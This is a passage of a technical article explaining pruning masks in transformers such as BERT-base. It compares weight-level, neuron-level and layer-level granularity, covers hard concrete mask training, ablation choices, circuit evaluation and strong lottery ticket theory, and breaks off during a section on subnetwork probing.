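# Granularity of pruning in transformers: what weight-level, neuron-level and layer-level masks reveal about a model

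## What a mask removes from a transformer

Pruning removes parts from a trained neural network. Engineers prune to make a model smaller or faster, while some researchers prune to learn how a model works. If the model can still do a task after most of its parts are removed, the remaining parts may be the ones it uses for that task. Both groups use a mask, a set of on/off switches with one for each part that can be removed. The mask's granularity is the size of the part each switch controls, which can range from a single number (a weight) to a whole layer. The parts that remain after masking, with their weights unchanged, form a subnetwork.

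Most of this work now concerns transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. BERT-base, a text-encoding model that Google released in 2018, is a convenient example because it is small by today's standards and much of the pruning literature uses it.

### The parts

A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which in BERT-base has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base, each with two sublayers, attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer"). Each sublayer computes a new vector y from its input x and adds it to x, so that x + y goes on to the next sublayer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a sublayer adds stays available to all later sublayers unless one of them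 cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention sublayer consists of heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in BERT-base, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one token draws on another, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and where in the stream it goes. Software usually joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Removing a head therefore leaves the outputs of the other heads in the same sublayer unchanged.

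The MLP works on each token separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function transforms each one, and a second matrix reduces them back to 768. The 3,072 values in the middle are what people usually mean by the MLP's neurons.

LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. BERT applies it after every addition to the residual stream, and many later models apply it just before each sublayer. Masks rarely target LayerNorm, but it still acts on the activations left after masking and can amplify them if they are small.

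Each layer of BERT-base has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072 (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022, *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*). That makes about 7.1 million weights per layer and 84.9 million in all 72 matrices, excluding the token embeddings. A third of these weights are in attention and two thirds are in the MLPs.

### Masks within masks

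Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input x into an output Wx. A weight-level mask is a second matrix M of the same shape, filled with zeros and ones, and the masked network uses the entry-by-entry product of the two:

(W ⊙ M)ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

Row i of W holds all the weights that feed output i, and column j holds all the weights that multiply input j. A neuron-level mask has one switch per row, so Mᵢⱼ = rᵢ for every j, or one per column, so Mᵢⱼ = cⱼ for every i. To remove an attention head, one switch must cover 64 rows in each of the query, key and value matrices and the matching 64 columns of the output matrix. A layer-level mask uses a single value z for every entry of every matrix in the layer. A fine mask can make any change to the weights that a coarse one can, but not the reverse.

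Most matrices in BERT come with a bias, a constant added to each output, and masking the weights (W ⊙ M) leaves it in place. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights therefore still outputs a fixed value, whereas a mask on the neuron's output sets that output to zero.

Xia and colleagues prune at several levels at once. They keep a weight in an MLP only if the switches for its sublayer, its hidden neuron and its residual dimension are all on. The sublayer switch is redundant in principle, at least in attention, since turning off all 12 heads has the same effect as removing the sublayer. They added it because the search for a good mask rarely turned off all 12.

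Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that a neuron stays active until a weight-level mask has removed all its incoming weights. If a mask deleted 90% of the weights at random, a neuron with 768 inputs would lose them all with probability 0.9^768, or about 7 in 10^36. A very sparse weight-level mask can therefore leave practically every neuron active, each with a few dozen inputs.

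### How many masks there are

With n switches there are 2^n possible masks. For BERT-base the numbers come out as follows.

| One switch controls | Switches | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|
| a single weight | 84,934,656 | a number with 25.6 million digits |
| a row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | a number with about 25,000 digits |
| a hidden neuron of an MLP | 36,864 | a number with about 11,100 digits |
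| an attention head | 144 | 2.2 × 10^43 |
| a weight matrix | 72 | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| an attention or MLP sublayer | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| a layer | 12 | 4,096 |

One could test all 4,096 layer-level masks. Testing every sublayer mask at one per second would take 194 days, and anything finer needs a search that doesn't try every mask. The number of masks also affects how to interpret a success, because the more masks there are, the more likely it is that one of the masked models performs the task by a route the full model does not use.

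The gap between levels in the number of units has grown with model size. The models of two to four billion parameters in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

### What "neuron" and "layer" mean

Two rows of the table could both be called "neuron-level", and the literature contains other definitions. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), Cao, Sanh and Rush define a neuron as a block of 768 × 1 weights in any matrix, and they use "pruning layers" to mean masking entire matrices. (They give the size of all 72 matrices as 768 × 768, but only the 48 attention matrices are that size.) Li and Subramani count only the MLP's hidden activations as neurons. Haider and colleagues also count neurons inside attention, and in the MLP they mask neurons in both linear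 layers.

The meaning of "neuron" can change even within one piece of software. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a library for this kind of analysis, lets the user choose where to measure an MLP. By default, a "neuron" is one dimension of the MLP's input from, or output to, the residual stream. At the other setting, it is a hidden unit, of which there are typically four times as many.

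Papers also define "node" differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a node as a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to one residual channel, which correspond to rows and columns of the weight matrices. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of an image model, puts masks at eight places in each block, including LayerNorm outputs, for a total of 74,160 nodes. "Layer" can mean a transformer block with both sublayers, one sublayer, or, in the work of Cao and colleagues, a matrix. Comparing "neuron-level" results from two papers is of little use without checking what each mask entry covered.

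### What the survivors compute

If a mask removes all of layer 5, the residual stream passes directly from layer 4 to layer 6. It still contains the token embedding and the outputs of the first four layers, but lacks what layer 5 would have added. Every remaining component applies the same function as before, but those after layer 5 receive different inputs. This can do damage because layer 6 was not trained on such inputs, so a failure after the removal may reflect only this mismatch.

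A weight-level mask changes the functions of the parts it keeps. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) is active only when x₁ exceeds x₂. If the mask removes the second weight, the neuron outputs max(0, x₁) and responds to any positive x₁. It still feeds the same places, but the original model may contain no neuron that computes this function. A mask over millions of weights can change many functions at once.

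The effect of removing a neuron depends on how "neuron" is defined. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per hidden neuron, so removing a hidden neuron drops one term and leaves the others in that MLP unchanged, much as removing a layer drops one term from the residual stream. Some definitions also count a row of a query matrix as a neuron, and removing one is closer to removing a weight. The head remains, but each score it uses to compare tokens loses one of its 64 terms, which shifts its attention pattern.

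### Choosing a mask by score

One way to choose a mask with little compute is to score every weight and switch off the lowest-scoring ones. The oldest score in common use is magnitude, |Wᵢⱼ|, based on the assumption that a weight near zero contributes little. Magnitude pruning ranks the weights within each layer or across the whole network and removes those below a threshold.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong in large models. A weight's contribution to an output is the weight times its input. If w₁ is half the size of w₂ but x₁ is a hundred times larger than x₂, deleting the smaller weight does fifty times the harm. Differences of that order do occur: in language models above roughly six billion parameters, a few dimensions of the hidden state run about 100 times larger than the rest. Their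 score, which they named Wanda, therefore multiplies magnitude by the size of the input:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over a sample of text, which was 128 sequences in the Wanda experiments. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, reduced its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude alone and to 54.2% with Wanda. For the 65-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with magnitude alone and to 66.7% with Wanda.

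They also found that language models do better when the method compares weights only within the same row, so that each output loses the same share of its inputs. At 50% sparsity, every neuron loses half its input weights, so the method removes no neuron entirely.

Neither score refers to a particular task, but finding the part of a model behind one behaviour requires a score that does. For heads and the connections between them, a common choice is to multiply the difference between a component's activations on two contrasting inputs by the gradient of the task measure. This estimates how much swapping the activations would change the result, without running the model once per component.

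### Choosing a mask by gradient descent

Scores rate each part separately. The alternative is to optimise all the switches together by gradient descent on the task, with a penalty on the number left on. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a switch that is either 0 or 1 has no slope for it to follow.

The usual way around this is the hard concrete distribution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. Each switch gets an adjustable number, log α, and at every training step the procedure draws a random value z for the switch:

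1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature β controls how strongly s crowds towards the two ends.
3. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ. With the usual constants γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, s̄ lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

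Stretching pushes some values of s below 0 or above 1, and clipping then sets them to exactly 0 or 1. Without the stretching, z would come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. With log α = 0 and β = 0.66, the temperature that Haider and colleagues use, a draw of u = 0.05 gives s = 0.011, which stretches to −0.086 and clips to 0. A draw of 0.7 gives z = 0.84, and a draw of 0.95 gives exactly 1. The switch is fully off in 17% of draws, fully on in 17% and somewhere between in the rest. Raising log α shifts the draws towards 1. Since z varies smoothly with log α between the clipped ends, the gradient of the task loss can reach log α.

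The penalty uses the probability that a switch is not zero, which has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of these probabilities. For the switch in the example the probability is 0.83, and at log α = −5 it would be 0.03. The penalty pushes every switch's probability down, and the task loss pushes it back up only for switches that help with the task. A larger λ gives a sparser mask. Louizos and colleagues also let a group of weights share a single z, and multiply the group's penalty term by its size. The same procedure can therefore produce weight-level, neuron-level or layer-level masks.

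At the end of training, the values have to become exact zeros and ones. Haider and colleagues keep a part if log α > β log(−γ/ζ), that is, if its switch is more likely than not to be nonzero. In the example, the cut-off is about −1.58. Xia and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the final sparsity matches the expected one. Louizos and colleagues did not force a binary choice. They drop the noise and compute min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)), which gives 0.04 for log α = −2, where the rule of Haider and colleagues would give 0. If many switches end training between 0 and 1, the rounded network can behave differently from the trained one, so the accuracy after rounding is what matters.

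Other methods avoid part of this. Gao and colleagues use a strict 0-or-1 step when running the model and substitute the slope of a smooth curve only when computing gradients. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), another software toolkit, offers both hard concrete masks and a non-random method that starts with soft switches and gradually hardens them.

Whether the weights stay frozen matters more for interpretation than any of these details. Louizos and colleagues train weights and switches together, which suits compression. Lepori and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only the switches, so the subnetwork uses only weights already present in the original model. Cao and colleagues also freeze the weights under the mask, but they train a small classifier on top of the model along with the switches, so some of the learning happens outside the mask.

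### What goes in the gap

Masking a weight simply sets it to zero, but masking a head or neuron requires choosing what the rest of the model receives in place of its output. Replacing a component's output is called ablation, and three replacements are in common use.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, and the only one that matches the product W ⊙ M, biases aside. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is arbitrary. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a rough constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information the head carried. Wang and colleagues used the average instead. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, sentences that first mention Mary and John and then have John handing someone a drink. The model had to supply the last word, "Mary", the name that had occurred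 only once. They took the average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs.

The third replacement is the component's output on a corrupted input, a prompt with the same form and a different answer. For a prompt about a war that started in 1950, Haider and colleagues use the same sentence with 1901. A component with mask value m then outputs m times its clean activation plus (1 − m) times its corrupted one. The components outside the circuit now contribute to a wrong answer, and those inside have to outweigh them. Researchers disagree about which replacement is right, and the choice can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when only the chosen components remained,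 the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values from another input.

### When a subnetwork counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of nodes, and the edges (connections) between them, proposed as the part of a model that performs a task. Lepori and colleagues call any subset of weights or neurons a subnetwork and reserve "circuit" for parts that perform some high-level function. The tests that distinguish the two come largely from Wang and colleagues, who proposed 26 attention heads as the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They measured performance, F, as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model, M, averaged 3.56.

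Faithfulness measures how well the circuit C alone, with everything else ablated, does what the full model M does. Wang and colleagues measure it as the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|. The difference for their circuit was 0.46, meaning it kept 87% of the model's performance. Many later papers use a ratio instead. Seth and colleagues subtract the model's score on corrupted inputs from both the circuit's score and the model's, then divide the circuit's result by the model's, so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The ratio can exceed 1, and it falls below 0 when the isolated circuit does worse than the model does on corrupted inputs.

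A faithful circuit may still omit mechanisms that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices for the task, so a circuit containing only one of them passes the faithfulness test perfectly. The completeness test is meant to detect such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit C, removing K should hurt the circuit and the full model M equally, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should stay small. The simplest case is to remove the entire circuit. If the model still does the task, the circuit was incomplete. Checking every subset of 26 heads is impractical, and the result depends on how thorough the search is. Random subsets gave small differences, but a greedy search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score.

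Removing almost any part of a transformer hurts its performance somewhat, so the drop from removing a circuit needs a baseline. Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and mix of heads and MLPs, and count only the extra damage from removing the circuit.

The full model passes both tests trivially, so a circuit must also be small. Wang and colleagues define this requirement as minimality, meaning that for each node there should be some set of other nodes whose removal makes that node's contribution visible. Most papers report only density, the share of weights, nodes or edges that the mask keeps, which depends heavily on the unit counted. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but the circuit is 1.1% of the model when they count each head separately at each token position.

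## What masks can build in a random network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, writing relu(a) for max(0, a):

y = 2·relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

A neuron-level mask has two switches here, so it can reach four functions:

- y itself, with both neurons on
- 2·relu(x₁ + x₂), with only the first on
- −relu(x₁ − x₂), with only the second on
- 0, with both off

A weight-level mask can keep or remove each of the four input weights and two output weights. If it removes the two weights on x₂, both neurons compute relu(x₁), and the output becomes 2·relu(x₁) − relu(x₁) = relu(x₁). No neuron-level mask produces this function, and neither neuron in the original network computes it. The 64 weight-level masks produce 16 different functions, and neuron-level masks cannot produce 12 of them.

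In a wide network, the same freedom lets a mask turn random weights into almost any smaller network. Random networks are a useful test case because they are untrained, so whatever a masked one can do must come from the choice of mask.

### Rebuilding a network one weight at a time

In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a newly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that, trained on its own, can match the full network after training. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues conjectured this from experiments on image models. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues then proved a version for fully connected ReLU networks in *Proving the Lottery Ticket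 Hypothesis* (2020).

The target is any such network with l layers and bounded weights. The random network has 2l layers, with each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If the random network is wide enough, then with high probability some weight-level mask brings its output within ε of the target's for every input vector of norm at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the number of inputs, the target's width and depth, and 1/ε. The resulting "weight-subnetwork" has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

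The proof rebuilds the target weight by weight. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. A ReLU neuron passes only positive values, so the proof uses the identity a = relu(a) − relu(−a) to write 0.3x as relu(0.3x) − relu(−0.3x). Among many random hidden neurons, one will have a weight near 0.3 on x and an output weight near 1, and another will have a weight near −0.3 on x and an output weight near −1. The mask keeps those two neurons and cuts all their other inputs, so together they compute roughly 0.3x. Rebuilding every weight in a target layer this way takes two random layers, so the random network is twice as deep as the target.

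Because near matches are rare, reproducing a single weight to within 0.01 with 99% probability takes about 850,000 random hidden neurons, by the bound in the paper's appendix.

### What choosing neurons can do

Malach and colleagues also studied masks that can only keep or remove whole neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, they compared these "neuron-subnetworks" with random features models, in which the hidden neurons stay random and only the output weights are trained. The two are equally powerful, up to a polynomial increase in width and a rescaling of the output.

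One direction is immediate, since a neuron-subnetwork is a random features model in which the removed neurons have an output weight of zero. The other direction treats a very wide random network as many narrow ones side by side. In each narrow network, the mask keeps a neuron only if its random output weight is close to the value that training would have given it. This removes most of the neurons in each narrow network, but which ones it removes varies at random, and the average over many narrow networks comes close to the trained model.

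This restricts both methods, because neither can adjust what a hidden neuron responds to. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2019 that random features cannot approximate some single ReLU neurons unless the number of features or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Malach and colleagues concluded that neuron-level masks have the same limitation. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues summarise Malach and colleagues' paper as proving that optimising the weights is equivalent to pruning neurons, but the equivalence holds only for the output weights.

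Malach and colleagues prove that a neuron-level mask on a random layer can still fit any finite set of labelled examples, provided the layer is wide enough and the examples meet a fairly standard condition. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples. A neuron-level mask that gets every training example right could therefore, in principle, have come from a network that was never trained on the task.

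### Sums of random weights

The figure of 850,000 neurons above comes from searching for one random weight close to the target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) instead adds several random weights together to approximate the target.

Ten random numbers between −1 and 1 will typically include one about 0.1 away from a given target. But each number can be in or out of a sum, so the ten give 2^10 = 1,024 sums, spread over a range about 5 wide with an average gap of about 0.005. Twenty numbers give over a million sums with an average gap of about 0.00001. Because each extra number doubles the number of sums, the quantity of numbers needed for an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε when the mask has to pick a single number. Lueker proved the underlying result about random sums in 1998.

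To get a sum from a network, the mask leaves many hidden neurons with the same single input, x, so they all change slope at x = 0. For positive x, each neuron with a positive input weight contributes x times its input weight times its output weight, and the mask determines which of these terms remain. Neurons with a negative input weight do the same for negative x.

For targets of width d and depth l, this reduces the required width to order d·log(dl/ε), still with twice the depth (the probability of failure also enters the logarithm). A single random network is enough for every target of that size, each with its own mask. Pensia and colleagues also show that the logarithm is unavoidable, because a two-layer random network of width below order d·log(1/ε) has too few masks to approximate every target.

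One experiment used masks on random weights to rebuild a trained two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, which classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 97.19% accuracy. For each of the network's 397,000 weights, a solver looked for a subset of about 21 random numbers that summed to the weight within 0.01. This took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the rebuilt network had the same accuracy. Because the solver had the trained weights to copy, the experiment confirms that suitable masks exist but gives little evidence of how easily one could find them from data alone.

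Liu and colleagues report that other researchers have since extended the theory to convolutional networks and reduced the depth from 2l to l + 1.

### How much weaker neuron-level masks are

The 2019 result on random features concerned neurons with very large biases, which left open whether the bias was causing the difficulty. Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, removed it. Their target is one ReLU neuron with d inputs and no bias. The random network has one hidden layer, also without biases, and normally distributed input weights. They prove that a neuron-level mask needs a starting network with at least

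N = min(c₀·d/ε, 2^(c₁d))

hidden neurons, where c₀ and c₁ are unspecified constants. Below that, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, every choice of neurons misses the target by at least a constant times ε somewhere in a ball of inputs. For weight-level masks they cite Pensia and colleagues, whose construction needs only order d·log(d/ε).

The bound requires at least two inputs and output weights that are all 1, or at least bounded away from zero. The target's weight vector has length √d; for a vector of length 1, the first term falls to √d/ε. The second term stops the bound from growing once ε is smaller than about d/2^(c₁d). If the output weights are also random, drawn from a normal distribution, Ferré and colleagues get a weaker bound of order √d·log(d)/ε. This bound has no cap, so it is the one that holds for arbitrarily small errors.

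With d = 100, natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Kind of mask | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-level, output weights fixed (at least) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |
| Neuron-level, output weights random (at least) | 4,600 | 460,000 | 100 times |
| Weight-level (enough) | 920 | 1,380 | 1.5 times |

Only the growth column means much, since the true constants are unknown. The first row assumes that the cap lies above both values. The growth matters most in deep networks because errors compound from layer to layer, so each layer has to be more accurate as the target gets deeper and wider.

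The difference comes from where each neuron's output bends. With one input and no bias, every ReLU neuron bends at x = 0, so keeping several neurons just adds their slopes. Choosing neurons is then as good as choosing weights, which is why the theorem excludes d = 1.

With two inputs and the target relu(x₁ + x₂), we can hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁ = t. The target becomes relu(t + 1), which is flat up to t = −1 and then rises. A random neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ bends at t = −w₂/w₁, so each neuron bends at a different place. To match the target, the neurons that the mask keeps must together produce one bend close to t = −1 and no other large bends.

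Ferré and colleagues divide the line into bins of width ε and imagine adding the kept neurons one at a time. As long as most bins are free of bends, a new neuron is much more likely to put a bend in a clean bin than to cancel an existing one. The number of spoiled bins tends to rise, and the chance of ending with none falls exponentially with the number of neurons kept, levelling off at around 1/ε neurons. The same thing has to succeed on about d/2 separate lines, each using its own pair of inputs, so the exponent is multiplied by d. If the number of hidden neurons N is below order d/ε, the 2^N possible masks are too few tries to make up for such small odds. (The cap comes from counting the masks that keep only a few neurons.)

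A weight-level mask avoids unwanted bends in the layer's output by leaving each hidden neuron with only one input. Each neuron then bends only where its input is zero, and these bends cancel in pairs because relu(a) − relu(−a) = a. The layer therefore computes x₁ + x₂, and a further ReLU applied to this sum puts a bend in the right place, where x₁ + x₂ = 0.

The network that Ferré and colleagues analyse for neuron-level masks lacks this extra ReLU, so the comparison is not exact. Without it, a weight-level mask would also need a hidden neuron that happens to bend near t = −1, and the logarithmic width would not be enough. Adding the ReLU to the neuron-level case would provide that bend but leave the stray ones, so a large gap should remain. The theorem does not cover that case, however.

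Neuron-level masks may need an even larger random network. Ferré and colleagues conjecture that the required size grows exponentially with d, and they prove this for masks that keep only one neuron.

### Attention

None of this covers attention, where the model multiplies two projections of its input. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, November 2025) covers that case.

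An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Otsuka and colleagues treat the target's product as a single matrix and mask the two random matrices, as a two-layer network, to reproduce it. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many random terms, so the subset-sum argument applies. Matching the target's query and key matrices separately would fail, because a mask can only keep each random entry or set it to zero. The value and output matrices are also multiplied together, so the same method works for them. Attention already has these pairs of matrices, so the random version needs no additional layers.

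The result requires wide random heads, each with a hidden dimension of order d·log(H·d^(3/2)) for H heads and d-dimensional inputs. The logarithm also depends on ε. At BERT-base's size, with the constant set to 1 and ε left out, this is about 9,600, compared with 64 in an actual BERT head. The error bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers such as LayerNorm.

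In a small synthetic task, the error fell with the head dimension n as 0.8·e^(−0.06n), halving about every 12 dimensions. Another experiment trained masks on randomly initialised GPT-2 models of three sizes, using text from Wikipedia. The proof assumes query and key weights n^(1/4) times as large as usual, or about 2.8 times in these models. Scaling the weights this way lowered the masked models' loss, which approached that of trained models, and the best factor was close to 2.8 at every size.

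### Masks found by gradient descent

Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best weight-level mask for every task. The same is true of finding the best weights by training, but gradient descent often works well anyway.

An early example is *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), which describes masking as a form of training. One mask kept only the weights that were large and had their original sign after training. Applied to the untrained network, it gave 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Another method, which learned a probability of keeping each weight, reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10.

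Ramanujan and colleagues improved on this with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the top-scoring share of weights in each layer. The weights never change, and gradient descent updates the scores. If w connects neuron u to neuron v, its score changes by

−α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

where α is the step size, L the loss, I_v the input to v and Z_u the output of u. The score goes up when the signal through w would push v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. This applies to weights that are currently off as well, so they can return.

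Their main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, and gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign. When they kept only the best 30% of the weights, about 20.6 million, the network classified 73.3% of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, also scores 73.3%, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scores 78.1%. The distribution of the random weights matters, since the masked network reached only 67.95% when they were normally distributed.

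On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks, which is largest at 50%. Widening the network while the mask kept the same number of weights also helped, which fits this explanation because the mask then has more weights to choose from. In the ImageNet case, the masked network stores what it has learned in the choice of which 30% of the weights to keep, which takes about 60 million bits to specify.

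*Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of these subnetworks as settled and modifies edge-popup to find them reliably, using about as much compute as ordinary training.

### Masks in place of fine-tuning

Pretrained language models are the case that matters for interpretation. They are usually adapted to a task by fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task and may change every weight. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead froze the weights and trained only a weight-level mask. They tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on eleven tasks, including judging sentiment, tagging parts of speech and recognising names. They also masked the classifier on top of the model, which had random weights, so no weights were trained.

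For BERT, the masked model scored within 0.7 points of the fine-tuned one on all eleven tasks. A few of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| BERT, whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| RoBERTa, the same task (RTE) | 78.2 | 69.2 |
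| DistilBERT, choosing a plausible continuation (SWAG) | 72.5 | 71.0 |

RoBERTa on RTE is the clear exception. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because RTE is the smallest of the datasets, with 2,500 training examples.

In these runs, the masks started with 5% of the weights off in the upper ten of BERT's twelve layers. Starting with 3% to 10% off generally worked. Starting with 95% off did badly because it throws away most of what the model learned in pretraining, so the masks do depend on the pretrained weights. Starting with 1% off also hurt, apparently because it left the optimisation too little room.

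Several checks suggest that masking changes a model in much the same way as fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along a straight line from the fine-tuned weights to the masked weights. Models adapted to one set of film reviews performed about the same on another set, scoring 84.8% with masking and 85.3% with fine-tuning. Masks trained from different random starts differed but performed similarly, so more than one mask can work for a task.

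Later work applies the idea to larger models. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a mask on a language model that has already been fine-tuned, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains masks for models that handle images and text. It also includes a "soft" version whose continuous values rescale weights as well as removing them.

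### Found or built

A subnetwork found by training a weight-level mask on a language model may perform a task well for either of two reasons. The model may already have used those weights to perform the task, or training the mask may have built a new function from weights that served other purposes, as with relu(x₁) in the two-neuron example. Good performance fits both explanations, and keeping the weights frozen doesn't rule out the second, since the weights in the random image networks were frozen too.

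Zhao and colleagues' results make the second explanation a practical concern. Their masks did about as well as fine-tuning, through a similar process. A fine-tuned model's accuracy doesn't prove that the original model could already do the task, and neither does the accuracy of a masked one. The pretrained weights clearly contributed, but that doesn't show they already contained a complete mechanism for the task.

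It is less clear how far the theorems apply to trained transformers, because they assume independent random weights, and training breaks that assumption. They also need far more width than real models have. The version of the subset-sum bound that Otsuka and colleagues use requires about 14,000 hidden neurons to reproduce an arbitrary 768 × 768 matrix to within 0.01, with the constant set to 1. BERT-base has 3,072 per MLP. So the theorems do not imply that a mask can turn BERT into an arbitrary network.

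However, most tasks require much less than reproducing an arbitrary matrix. The masked network only has to answer a few thousand examples correctly, and masking may work better on trained weights than on random ones. The experiments reached high accuracy in networks much smaller than the theorems would require.

Sparsity limits what a mask can build, but only to a degree. The masks on random image networks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, whereas researchers looking for circuits often keep a few percent or less. But there are still about 10 to the power of two million masks that keep exactly 1% of BERT-base's weights, and later work has found small circuits even for a nonsense task.

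Coarser masks can build less in a random network. Ferré and colleagues show that it is hard to build even one specific new neuron from random neurons. A small set of neurons from a trained model that performs a task accurately is therefore better evidence than a weight-level mask would give that training shaped those neurons for something related. It is not proof, because a neuron-level mask on a wide enough random layer can fit a finite set of examples. Choosing a layer-level mask for a 12-layer model can contribute at most 12 bits.

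These arguments don't establish how well a mask must perform to be convincing for a particular model and task. Determining that requires a control, such as running the same mask search on a copy of the model with random weights.

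## Probing BERT with masks from single weights to whole matrices

In 2021, Cao and colleagues trained masks on BERT-base to find out what it had learned about language before any fine-tuning. As a control, they also trained masks on copies of the model with random weights. They varied how much of the model each switch in the mask controls, from a whole weight matrix down to a single weight.

The usual way to find out what a model encodes is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors and predicts something about each word, such as its part of speech. If the probe does well, the vectors presumably contain that information, but the probe may instead have learned the task from its thousands of labelled training examples. A linear probe has limited capacity to do this, but it misses anything the model encodes non-linearly. An MLP probe can extract more from the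 vectors, but it can also learn more of the task from the examples.

Cao and colleagues' alternative, subnetwork probing, trains hard concrete masks on BERT's frozen weights, together with a final classifier that turns BERT's output vectors into answers. The sparsity penalty is zero for the first quarter of training, rises over the next half and then stays constant. The MLP probe used for comparison has the same final classifier but adds one hidden layer, ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀx)), where U and V are 768 × r matrices and a smaller r makes the probe weaker.

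### Nine block sizes

Each switch controls a rectangular block of weights within one matrix. Cao and colleagues used nine block sizes:

| Block (rows × columns) | Weights per switch | Switches if all 72 matrices were 768 × 768 | Switches at BERT's actual sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 ("layer") | 589,824 | 72 | 144 |
| 768 × 192 | 147,456 | 288 | 576 |
| 768 × 24 | 18,432 | 2,304 | 4,608 |
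| 768 × 6 | 4,608 | 9,216 | 18,432 |
| 768 × 1 ("neuron") | 768 | 55,296 | 110,592 |
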